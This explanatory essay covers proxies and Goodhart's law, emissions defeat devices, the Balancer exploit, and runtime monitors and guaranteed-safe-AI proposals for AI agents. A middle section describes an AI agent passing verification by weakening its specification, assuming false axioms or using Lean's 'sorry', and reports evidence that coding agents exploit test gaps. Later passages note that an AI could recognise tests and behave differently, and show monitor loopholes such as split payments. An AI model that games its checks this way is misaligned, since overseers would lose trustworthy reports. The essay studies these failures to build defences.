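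Their measure of success also has a weakness, because the monitor and the collusion score both use market concentration and specialisation. The experiment therefore shows that firms reduce what the institution fines them for, but not necessarily that they compete. High concentration can also arise without collusion. In the one-product example, a firm with costs of $70 would sell nothing in competition with a rival whose costs are $40, so the rival would have the whole market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds, and that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test.

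Policy engines, which check an AI agent's actions against written rules before allowing them, have the same problem when they monitor only one agent.

### Who may set the specification

People who write specifications often make decisions that affect others. A carmaker that chooses b = 6 instead of 4 decides how much risk to impose on the people in the car ahead, who have no contract with it. Specification writers could ask everyone affected, but they would still need a way to combine the answers.

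This can be straightforward for a single number. If each person has a favourite following distance and likes other distances less the further they are from it, the median favourite wins a majority vote against any alternative. A vote over several issues may have no such winner. Suppose a river authority can afford only one of three measures: a lower discharge limit, a filter for the smell or a fund for workers. Three equally large groups rank them as follows.

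| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglers | Limit | Filter | Fund |
| Neighbours | Filter | Fund | Limit |
| Workers | Fund | Limit | Filter |

Two of the three groups prefer the limit to the filter, two prefer the filter to the fund, and two prefer the fund to the limit. Whichever measure the authority chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The authority can break the cycle by fixing the order of the votes or giving some groups more weight, but then the result depends on who chose the procedure.

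ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, treats this as an open problem in its programme on verifying AI systems. Ammann asks in *Safeguarded AI* how choices about acceptable risk can be informed by the people they affect and seen by them as legitimate. The programme, which has since changed course in other ways, is interested in public deliberation and in mathematical bargaining methods that work with only partial knowledge of people's preferences. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams working on these social questions. One, at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine preferences about safety, another is developing ways to write specifications through deliberation, and a third works on AI systems that follow the law.

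Existing law answers part of the question, since a legislature has more authority than a programmer to decide how to calculate welfare debts. But people also need a way to challenge a specification once it is in use, and Ammann includes "contestability" among the things that institutions must sustain. Robodebt shows that people can lack an effective way to challenge a formula even when they can appeal individual decisions. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them. The people who had appealed were relieved of their debts, but the formula stayed in use for everyone else until late 2019.

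## What happens when someone optimises against the rule

The limit of 100 kg a day may protect the fish while nobody at the plant thinks much about it. On a typical day the plant releases perhaps 60 kg of one pollutant, and a lower recorded total means a cleaner river. Suppose the owners offer the managers a bonus for the highest output the rule allows. The managers might release exactly 100 kg every day, even in a drought, or switch to a chemical the rule doesn't cover. The recorded total would still be within the limit, but it would be a much poorer guide to whether the fish are safe.

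The recorded total is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people cannot measure or define directly. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually shorten it to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

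### Dividing ten units of water

For example, a town might have 10 units of water to divide between its fields, which get x, and its river, which keeps y. The value to the town is √x + √y, so each extra unit in one place is worth less than the one before. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 4.47.

The town pays its water manager according to x alone. At first the fields get 3 units and the river keeps 7, for a value of 4.38. The value rises as the manager raises x from 3 to 5, so anyone who looked at the records from this period would conclude that x was a good measure of the town's welfare. But the manager has no reason to stop at 5. At x = 7 the value falls back to 4.38, and at x = 10, with the river dry, it is 3.16.

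Now the town adds an invariant, "y is at least 2". The manager gives the fields 8 units and leaves 2, which prevents most of the loss. The value is 4.24, about 5% below the best possible.

Now suppose that the same 10 units also feed the town's wells, which get z, but nobody mentioned them. The value is now √x + √y + √z, and the best split, a third each, gives 5.48. The manager still gives the fields 8 units and the river 2, so the wells get nothing and the value is 4.24. The invariant still holds, but it doesn't protect the wells. If someone thought of the wells, they could add a second invariant, "z is at least 2", which would raise the value to 5.28.

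### The theorem behind the example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U is continuous and increases with each of them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot then keeps improving a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

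Their first theorem states that if the robot's changes settle at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so its changes would not have settled. This is why the river runs dry in the first version of the example and the wells run dry in the last.

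The final state need not be terrible, because an omitted attribute's floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the possible states at least as good as u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that this guarantee fails without compactness.

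An example of the second theorem needs quantities that can be negative, as savings can when someone goes into debt. The amount of water in a river cannot be. Suppose that x and y can both be negative, that x + y ≤ 10, and that the utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y). The best choice, x = 5 and y = 5, gives a utility of about −0.06. If y can fall to −5, a robot that maximises x chooses x = 15 and y = −5, which gives about −32. If y can fall to −10, the result is about −1,024.

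An invariant such as "y is at least 2" raises the minimum value of one attribute. The theorem applies if even one omitted attribute has a low minimum, so a designer who protects nine out of ten omitted attributes can still lose all the value because the tenth is unprotected.

However, the theorem describes the end of an unlimited search and does not show how soon the damage begins. It also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, but a cleaner industrial process is sometimes also cheaper. Many real systems never come near the limit of what their rules allow.

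A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward M for reaching a goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives M/20 per step for waiting at an intermediate stage, the agent scores higher by staying there. If it could reach the goal once every 1,000 steps, for instance, pursuing the goal would average about M/1,000 per step.

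### Changing the target in time

One remedy is to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces this idea through several papers, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. If the manager in the two-good example had stopped at x = 7, the town would have been no worse off than at the start. But someone who looks only at x cannot tell that 7 is a sensible place to stop.

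Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two others. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly at its starting value, any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge this is hard to arrange, because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. The side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning are attempts to do this.

The second remedy is for a person to revise the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot could destroy a lot of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by always choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of the constraint used up. When x is 8 and y is 2 in the water example, the sensitivity is about 0.18 for x and 0.35 for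 y, so the town should start paying the manager for y. Each choice is reliable only near the state where the person made it, so the robot must not change the world faster than the person can respond.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but it requires the person to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. A town that has forgotten about its wells would not have this information for them.

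### Cars that recognised the test

For many years, car makers in the European Union had to show that a new model met emission limits in a single laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed speed profile for 1,180 seconds. The test result was a proxy for emissions of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx) in ordinary driving, which the rule was meant to limit.

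One method of cleaning exhaust gas feeds some of it back into the engine, which can reduce performance, so a manufacturer could gain by cleaning thoroughly only during the emissions test. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) points out that having a single, precisely defined test made it trivial to write software that detected the test and turned the cleaning off at other times. Manufacturers sold millions of cars with such software over more than ten years.

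The best-known example is Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that lowered emissions during official tests. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University had driven two Volkswagen models on American roads and measured NOx at up to 35 times the legal limit, although the cars had passed in the laboratory. A proof that their software kept emissions below the limit throughout the official test could have been correct.

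### A definition of software doping

*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "software doping" for hidden functions that a manufacturer adds in its own interest, against the interests of users or society. Printers that refuse another company's compatible cartridge are a common example. Because intention is difficult to establish, the paper defines doping by what the software does. When an update disabled iPhones that independent shops had repaired, for example, people suspected a deliberate policy, but the cause was a fault in the update.

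Under the first definition, a program is clean if it gives the same output for the same standard input, whichever compatible cartridge or other accessory is attached. The printer fails this definition, but the car passes because the only standard inputs are the test conditions, and the car behaves well in all of them.

The second definition also covers conditions close to the standard ones. For a program S that gives one output for each input, S is robustly clean if, for every standard input i and every input i′,

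d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_i ⇒ d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κ_o.

Here d_in and d_out measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs, and κ_i and κ_o are agreed tolerances. A small change in how someone drives the car must not cause a large change in its exhaust emissions. This requirement is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy controller. The throttle setting x runs from 0 to 2, but the test covers only settings up to 1. NOx emissions equal x³ divided by twice the dose of cleaning fluid. An honest controller injects x² units of fluid, so it emits x/2. A cheating controller does the same up to x = 1 but injects only x units above that, where it emits x²/2. Both emit 0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 2 the honest controller emits 1 and the cheating one emits 2. With κ_i = 2 and κ_o = 1, the honest controller passes and the cheating controller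 fails, because its output changes by 1.5, which is more than κ_o.

Robust cleanness does not limit pollution by itself. A car that emits 500 mg of NOx per kilometre in every condition satisfies it, so a regulator needs an absolute limit as well. The definition also sets no requirement for inputs beyond the distance κ_i, so a manufacturer who knew the tolerance could cheat just outside it. D'Argenio and colleagues offer a more general version in which the permitted difference in output depends on the difference in input, but someone still has to choose how one depends on the other.

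### Testing real cars for doping

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) applied the definition to a Nissan NV200 on rollers, with tolerances of 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for NOx. A driver followed the standard cycle and two variants, one with harder acceleration at four points and one in which the target speed rose and fell by up to 5 km/h around the standard profile.

| Test drive | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from standard cycle |
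|---|---|---|
| Standard cycle | 180 | – |
| Harder acceleration | 204 | 24 |
| Rising and falling speed | 584 | 404 |

The last drive stayed within 14 km/h of the standard one but emitted more than three times as much NOx, which violates the contract. This is strong evidence that the car's emissions depend sharply on small details of driving, but it does not prove that anyone intended this. The standard drive itself exceeded the European laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. The researchers note that this conflicts with the car's data sheet, and suggest it may be because their equipment lacked calibration and they did not apply the manufacturer's usual test optimisations.

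A human driver cannot follow a speed profile to the exact second either, so *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) extends the definition to allow small differences in timing.

Roller tests are expensive, and rental companies usually forbid them, so Biewer and colleagues looked for suspicious drives by computer. They recorded six trips on public roads in two Audi A6 diesels, one admitted in 2020 and the other in 2021. From these data they estimated how much NOx each car emits at a given speed and acceleration. A program then searched for a speed profile near the standard one that would break the contract. For the 2020 car, it found a profile with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, compared with 86 on the standard cycle. The difference of 96 exceeds the tolerance of 88. For the 2021 car, the worst profile found in 100 searches raised predicted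 emissions only from 9 to 11 mg/km. The team left testing these predictions in real cars to future work.

The search program optimises against the car maker's software much as the car maker optimised that software against the regulator's test. The search can find violations but cannot show that there are none, since an untested drive might still produce one.

The European Union has since replaced the old cycle with a more realistic one and added tests on public roads, where the driving varies. The road limits are looser than the laboratory limit, at 168 mg/km for cars admitted by 2020 and 120 for later ones.

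### The Balancer loss

The car makers knew the rule and planned around it, but in finance the people who search a rule for gaps often have no connection to those who wrote it. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange where people trade digital tokens through programs that run on blockchains. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) traces the loss, across nine networks, to code that had rounded numbers in the wrong direction for years. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer later put the total at $121.1 million and said that emergency measures had protected or recovered $45.7 million of it.

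Several firms had reviewed Balancer's code, including Certora, which specialises in verifying such programs. People who deposit tokens in a Balancer pool receive shares in it. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the company proved two main properties of these pools in 2022: users' shares never add up to more than the pool's recorded number of shares, and nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase.

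Both properties can hold while users lose money. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and assets worth $100, and a series of trades reduces the assets to $90. The users' shares still add up to 100 and nobody has created new ones, but each share is now worth 10% less. The proven properties did not limit how individual trades could change the pool's assets or how the code rounded amounts.

Certora names two properties that would have exposed the fault. One is that a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back never ends up with more than they started with. The other is that no user's action ever lowers the value of a share. Neither is harder to write down than what Certora had proved, but choosing the right property is much easier after the loss. Certora had also simplified the pool's arithmetic in its description of the system to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that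 this can hide small rounding errors.

In October 2021, the security company Trail of Bits reported a related rounding issue in another type of pool but gave it "undetermined severity" because the company could not establish whether anyone could exploit it. When Trail of Bits reviewed the affected type of pool in September 2022, the agreed scope excluded the library that contained the arithmetic.

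A rounding error of the smallest possible unit makes no noticeable difference to an ordinary trade, so reviewers who thought about typical use had some reason to consider it minor. But an attacker can search all the conditions the code permits for the few in which the error becomes profitable. Trail of Bits notes that the industry did not generally treat such errors as a serious risk in 2021, and that attackers moved on to them as easier opportunities became scarce.

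For the next version of Balancer, Certora proved the swap-and-return property only for simplified pools, because the full calculations were too complex for its tool, and covered the rest with tests. Trail of Bits recommends writing down every rounding invariant and adding controls that do not depend on having found the right invariant, such as limits on how fast money can leave and a way to pause the system.

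### When an AI system writes the specification and the proof

If an AI system writes the specification and proof as well as the program, it can also pass the check by changing what it has to prove. Asked to prove that the discharge controller keeps s ≤ 100, it could prove s ≤ 1,000 instead. It could add a precondition that every release is zero, or assume as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that the controller never exceeds its limit. In Lean, it could also write "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. In each case, a careless reader would see only that the proof was accepted.

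Ma and colleagues' audit of specifications for software issues gives some idea of how often a model's specifications require too little. Claude Opus 4.8 left out part of the behaviour that the issue required in 37% to 52% of its specifications, depending on which of three verifiers it used. It narrowed the inputs in only 0.8% to 5.0% and made faulty assumptions about existing code in 0% to 5.0%.

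These figures are counts of faults identified by other language models, not of attempts to cheat. An agent that omits half of an issue because it misread the text produces the same specification as one that omits it to make the proof easier, and the result is equally bad for someone who relies on the proof. The definition of software doping also doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate cheating.

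These faults rarely prevented a proof. Averaged over the three verifiers, the agent's success rate was 84.8% when its code only had to pass the project's hidden tests, and 84.7% when the code also had to satisfy the agent's own specification. An agent that controls the specification can adjust it until the proof succeeds.

Tests can be exploited in a similar way. When the agent had no specification, 85.0% of its repairs passed the hidden tests, but only 58.2% matched the known fix on every input auditors tried when looking for differences. Ma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that coding agents exploit such gaps in tests.

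The simplest countermeasure is to give the agent a specification it can't change, as Ma and colleagues did with a correct one. But someone still has to produce that specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes that agents write all three parts but that people review every change to the specification, which may be 25 lines long when the code has thousands.

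Hickey adds automatic checks to guard against an agent that quietly weakens a specification. The first check rejects any proof that relies on unproved axioms or on keywords such as "sorry". This would be too strict for the repairs in Ma and colleagues' study, which call existing functions that nobody has verified. Ma and colleagues allow axioms about those functions, but they run the real code on many inputs and reject any axiom that is violated even once.

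The next check guards against preconditions that contradict themselves. The agent must provide at least one input that satisfies the precondition and gives an output that satisfies the postcondition. A precondition that every release is zero would pass, since an input of zero meets both conditions. But Hickey, like Ma and colleagues, also requires the proof to fail on deliberately broken code. If every release is zero, changing the controller's plus sign to a minus sign makes no difference, so the proof still succeeds and the specification fails this test.

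Finally, a separate agent works from the original request alone and writes examples of correct inputs and outputs that the specification must imply. This would catch the bound s ≤ 1,000, because it permits a total of 500 kg and the request does not.

These checks are a proposal, and Hickey gives no figures for how many weakened specifications they catch. Their cost is somewhat clearer. In a trial on five Rust components, asking an agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost every time. The increase was less than 40% for the three cheapest and at most a factor of 2.9. The trial used one model and three runs per condition, and larger programs could cost proportionally more.

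## Enforcing rules on AI agents while they run

Proving what a program will do requires an exact description of its behaviour, and nobody has one for a language model that reads invoices and decides whom to pay. Engineers can instead leave the model unverified and put a small program, called a monitor, between it and everything it can affect. The monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule, so only the monitor needs a proof.

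The guard in the discharge controller already works this way. If a language model ran the plant and requested releases at random, the recorded total would still never exceed 100 kg, as long as every request had to pass the guard.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before the next one. Such a monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run separately, which excludes hyperproperties such as noninterference. The monitor must also halt a run that breaks the rule even if later steps would have repaired the violation, because it cannot determine whether the program will reach them. Finally, the monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property,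 so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples is a shop where customers pay before they are served. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until a customer who has paid is served. But it cannot enforce the liveness property that every customer who pays is eventually served, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a file" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps. Similarly, a monitor at the plant can keep the valve shut, but it can't stop the river's flow from falling after a release.

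When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one that implies it. For instance, to keep a program from leaking the contents of files, a monitor could forbid it to send any message after reading a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file yet. But this stricter rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider also warns that it works only if "send" covers every way the program can send a message.

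### Monitors that hold back or add actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can halt a program, suppress its actions and insert actions of their own. Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the accounts, which the program writes after it pays. The rule is broken between the two steps, so a monitor that can only halt would have to stop the program at the payment. The more powerful monitor reports to the program that the payment has gone through but holds it back until the program writes the entry, then releases both. If the program never writes the entry, the payment is never made.

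This technique can enforce any rule that meets three conditions. A program can check whether any finite run satisfies the rule, doing nothing satisfies it, and an endless run satisfies it exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. Every safety property meets the third condition, as do some liveness properties. "Every file the program opens is eventually closed" does not meet it if there are at least two files. A program could keep alternating between two files, always opening one before closing the other, so that at least one was open at every point after the first opening, even though the program eventually closed each file it opened.

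The monitor can hold back an action only if it can imitate the action's result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot, for example, hold back an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to allow the email.

### Shielding

While learning, a reinforcement-learning agent may try actions its designers would never allow in practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed a monitor called a shield, which a program builds from a rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

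Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second. Each second, the agent raises v by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the vehicle then moves v metres. The rule is that the vehicle never hits the wall, written as d ≥ 0.

1. The program marks every state in which the vehicle has hit the wall.
2. It then marks every state from which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
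3. While the agent runs, the shield looks up where each proposed action could lead. If that includes a marked state, the shield substitutes a different action.

A vehicle that brakes every second travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops, so the unmarked states are those where d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. If the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall at a speed of 4 and keeps that speed for another second, it will have 4 metres left but need 6 to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash. If it brakes instead, it will have 5 metres left at a speed of 3 and need only 3 to stop, so the shield makes it brake.

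The rule d ≥ 0 is not inductive, even with the shield in place. The search has in effect strengthened it to d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which is inductive under the shield.

A shield treats the agent as a black box and, according to *Follow the STARs* (2025), intervenes only when a violation would otherwise be certain. In most of the 2017 experiments, the shield also improved learning. A shield's main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. If the model assumes that braking slows the vehicle, but the road is too icy for that, the vehicle can hit the wall even though the shield is working as designed.

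### Checking a language model's tool calls

A language-model agent usually acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A call to a payment tool might have fields for the amount and the recipient's account. Because the fields have fixed types, a monitor can apply exact rules to them. In *ActGov* (2026), for example, software reduces the agent's history and proposed call to a finite set of records. A policy then maps those records to "allow" or "deny", and the tool runs only if the result is "allow". *Agentao* (2026) adds a third possible result, which is to ask a person.

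Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a monitor of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against rules the customer writes in a language called Cedar. The gateway allows a call only if a "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does.

The AWS documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with two requirements: only John may process refunds, and refunds are limited to "$500 or less". But the accompanying Cedar rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is slightly too strict, and the gateway will apply it the same way every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another enforcement system, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

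Standard Cedar rules consider only the current request. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, customers can also use a language called Dogwood to write rules that depend on earlier events in the same session. InfoQ (2026) reported that Dogwood's support for liveness properties was still planned in August 2026. Schneider's result implies that refusing calls cannot enforce such properties.

Rules that depend on earlier events need a reliable record of them. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, builds this record only from actual tool results and what the user has said. The agent therefore cannot get a payment through just by claiming that somebody approved it.

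Some agents can also run arbitrary commands on a computer, and the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the operations it observes into typed actions such as "copy" and "upload", and keeps the results only if the policy allows every action. If the agent copies a sensitive file into a report, the report becomes sensitive too. *Tether* then refuses an upload command that it allowed before the copy, even though the command's text has not changed.

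The translation over-approximates information flow. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it contained information from the first. It can therefore control information flow, which is a hyperproperty, by enforcing a stricter safety property. The team proved seven invariants of its policy in Lean. The translation is part of the trusted base, and the team tested it with randomly generated file operations.

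### A £500 limit on payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills under the rule "no payment above £500 without approval". With a for the amount, the monitor checks that

a > 500 ⇒ approved.

The agent could make six payments of £450, a total of £2,700, without anyone approving them. Each payment satisfies the rule, which does not limit their sum.

A running total fixes this. Let U be the total the agent has paid without approval that day. The monitor allows another unapproved payment only if U + a ≤ 500. The first payment raises U to 450. The second would raise it to 900, so it needs approval. The same proof as for the discharge controller shows that U ≤ 500 is an invariant.

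The total also has to cover the right sessions and tools. In the AWS product, the "policy session" determines how much history a rule can use. If U reset to zero in each session, the agent could make the six payments by making one per session. The monitor must also count payments made through any other tool, just as Schneider's rule had to cover every way of sending a message.

Suppose a fraudster sends the company a convincing invoice for £400, and the agent pays it as the first payment of the day. The payment passes both rules. A genuine plumber's bill could have the same amount and description, and an account number doesn't show whether its owner did any work. The harm depends on a fact outside the action's fields, so a rule that uses only those fields can't distinguish the two payments.

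The company could add a fact to the record, such as whether the payee is a known counterparty. *NOMOS* mentions a policy that allows payments only to known counterparties. This would stop a payment to the fraudster's new account, but also the first payment to a new plumber. It would not stop a payment to a dishonest supplier who was already on the list. Whoever adds suppliers to the list would then have to make the judgement that the monitor could not.

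A language model can also make that judgement. In *Sapien* (2026), a rule can include a condition in ordinary language, such as "the invoice looks genuine", which a separate model evaluates. A proof about the monitor would then show that no payment goes out unless the model accepts the invoice, but not that the invoice is genuine. Sistla and colleagues conclude that if a harmful action breaks no rule about how data flows through a system, no formal safeguard can prevent it without making the agent less useful.

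### Budgets shared by several agents

Agents that share a budget can together overspend it, just as plants that share a limit can exceed it when two of them check the ledger at the same moment. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 budget from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If both act at once, they spend $105,000.

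In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central checker, the "meta-agent", works out what state each change would produce and tests that state against every invariant. It then accepts the change, rejects it or refers it to a person, and records the decision. If the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every later state, because the state can change only through the checker. This is true whatever the agents propose, and even if the code that calculates the new state is faulty, because the checker tests the result.

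One application checks insurance claims for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days is covered for three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a positive result the limit is one a week. Suppose such a patient has a detailed test on 23 March and a positive screening test on 26 March. A billing agent with the old record would treat another detailed test on 26 March as covered. The central checker has the new result and would reject the claim because the last detailed test was only three days earlier.

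The guarantee does not cover an invariant that misstates the policy. A person who decides a referred case can also approve a change that breaks an invariant. Sterling supports the design with proofs and working code, not with measurements of how well agents perform under it. A language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs. Sterling caught errors in earlier versions and considers the final versions sound.

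Ye and Tan (2026) report measurements in *Agent Contracts* and cite a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Their contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and conditions for stopping. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget, so the delegated budgets can't total more than the original.

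In one experiment, a pair of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without. With the contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance. However, the agents with the contract had three rounds of revision instead of six and received updates on their remaining budget. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the reduction in tokens came from enforcing the token limit.

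In another experiment, three agents shared a budget on each of 50 research tasks. Ye and Tan report that the agents' combined allocations never exceeded the budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens when its own limit was 40,000. The monitor receives a call's token count only after the call has finished, so it can prevent the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit.

Before allowing a call, a stricter monitor could reserve the most tokens the call might use. If an agent had used 30,000 of its 40,000 tokens and a call could use up to 16,000, the monitor would refuse the call, even if the call would probably have needed only 2,000.

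### Legitimate work that strict rules block

Sistla and colleagues measured how often their monitor blocked harmless work. It stopped 5 of 218 harmless runs on one set of computing tasks (2.3%) and 69 of 1,372 on another (5.0%). In 50 of these 74 cases, the agent had tried to edit a protected file without being asked to. In 7, it contacted an outside computer that the task had not mentioned. In the other 17, a broad search opened files marked secret, and the monitor treated the agent as having read them.

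The team considers the first two groups justified refusals. On that view, the monitor clearly erred in about 1% of the harmless runs. But the figures cover only runs in which Tether could interpret every action, and the team had based each task's permissions on its description. A company with less tidy tasks, or less time to write permissions, might see more refusals.

Blocking some actions can make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before each tool call could raise the share of tasks that agents completed. Some of the blocked calls would have changed a database in a way that made the task impossible to finish.

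AWS lets customers run a temporal policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. At the company with the £500 limit, this would show how many genuine bills the rule would have held up. It would not identify fraudulent payments that the rule allowed, because the log would list them as ordinary permitted payments.

### Harms that appear after the action

The company may not learn about the fraudulent invoice for weeks, and by then the money will be gone. The monitor could hold every payment for a day, as Ligatti and colleagues' monitors hold back actions. This would help only if someone discovered the fraud within the day, and it would delay urgent bills.

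Fines, like those in the simulated market of AI firms, also come after the action. They may deter an agent trying to gain from breaking a rule, but the agent that paid the fraudster had been deceived and broken no rule.

The running total at least limits the loss, because the agent cannot pay out more than £500 a day without approval, even if it misjudges an invoice. But that could still come to £15,000 over 30 days, and the limit does not apply to a payment that the fraudster has persuaded a person to approve. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but send more genuine bills to that person, leaving less time to check each one.

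## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

The company's payment monitor decides from a few recorded facts, such as the amount and the payee. It could refuse more harmful payments if it could also predict their effects. Some researchers want to check the actions of powerful AI systems this way, using a world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's actions change its surroundings.

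*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and described their three shared parts. The world model gives the possible consequences of an action. The safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable. The verifier proves that an action satisfies the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. A "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world lets an action through only if the verifier approves it.

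Suppose an AI system plans the plant's releases. The world model allows any river flow of at least 400 million litres a day, and the specification limits the concentration to 0.2 mg per litre. A plan to release 80 kg passes because the concentration can't exceed 80/400 = 0.2 mg per litre, while a plan to release 100 kg fails because it could reach 0.25. The verifier needs no information about how the AI system chose the plan, so the system can be a neural network that nobody understands.

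Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

Proponents expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But people wrote the rules of chess, whereas they have to use data to infer the rules that govern a river or an economy.

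### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the river.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI system may release anything |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | A panel reviews the plant's behaviour |
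| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | "Keep the river healthy" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | s ≤ 100 |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some concepts | "The river is healthy every day", where a trained network decides what counts as healthy |
| 5 | A formal rule that AI builds from parts, all of which people audit | A long definition of river health that biologists check part by part |
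| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to the river and everyone who uses it |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in all contexts | A formula for human values, including the value of rivers |

Rules are first written as logical formulas at level 3, which includes most of the proofs about software and aircraft. At level 4 the formula covers more, but its most important term is defined inside a neural network, where people can't inspect it. An example is a payment rule that depends on whether a language model classifies an invoice as genuine. At level 5 people can inspect the whole rule, and at level 6 they have also written it themselves. The ranking does not measure how likely anyone is to succeed.

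The proposal does not need level 7. It does need a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimising. "At most 0.2 mg per litre" qualifies, but "as clean as possible" does not. For broader rules, the paper points to the causal definitions of harm by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. (Halpern is also one of its authors.)

World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 4, someone has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The bound s ≤ 100 is at level 5, and it cannot protect the fish because it uses no world model.

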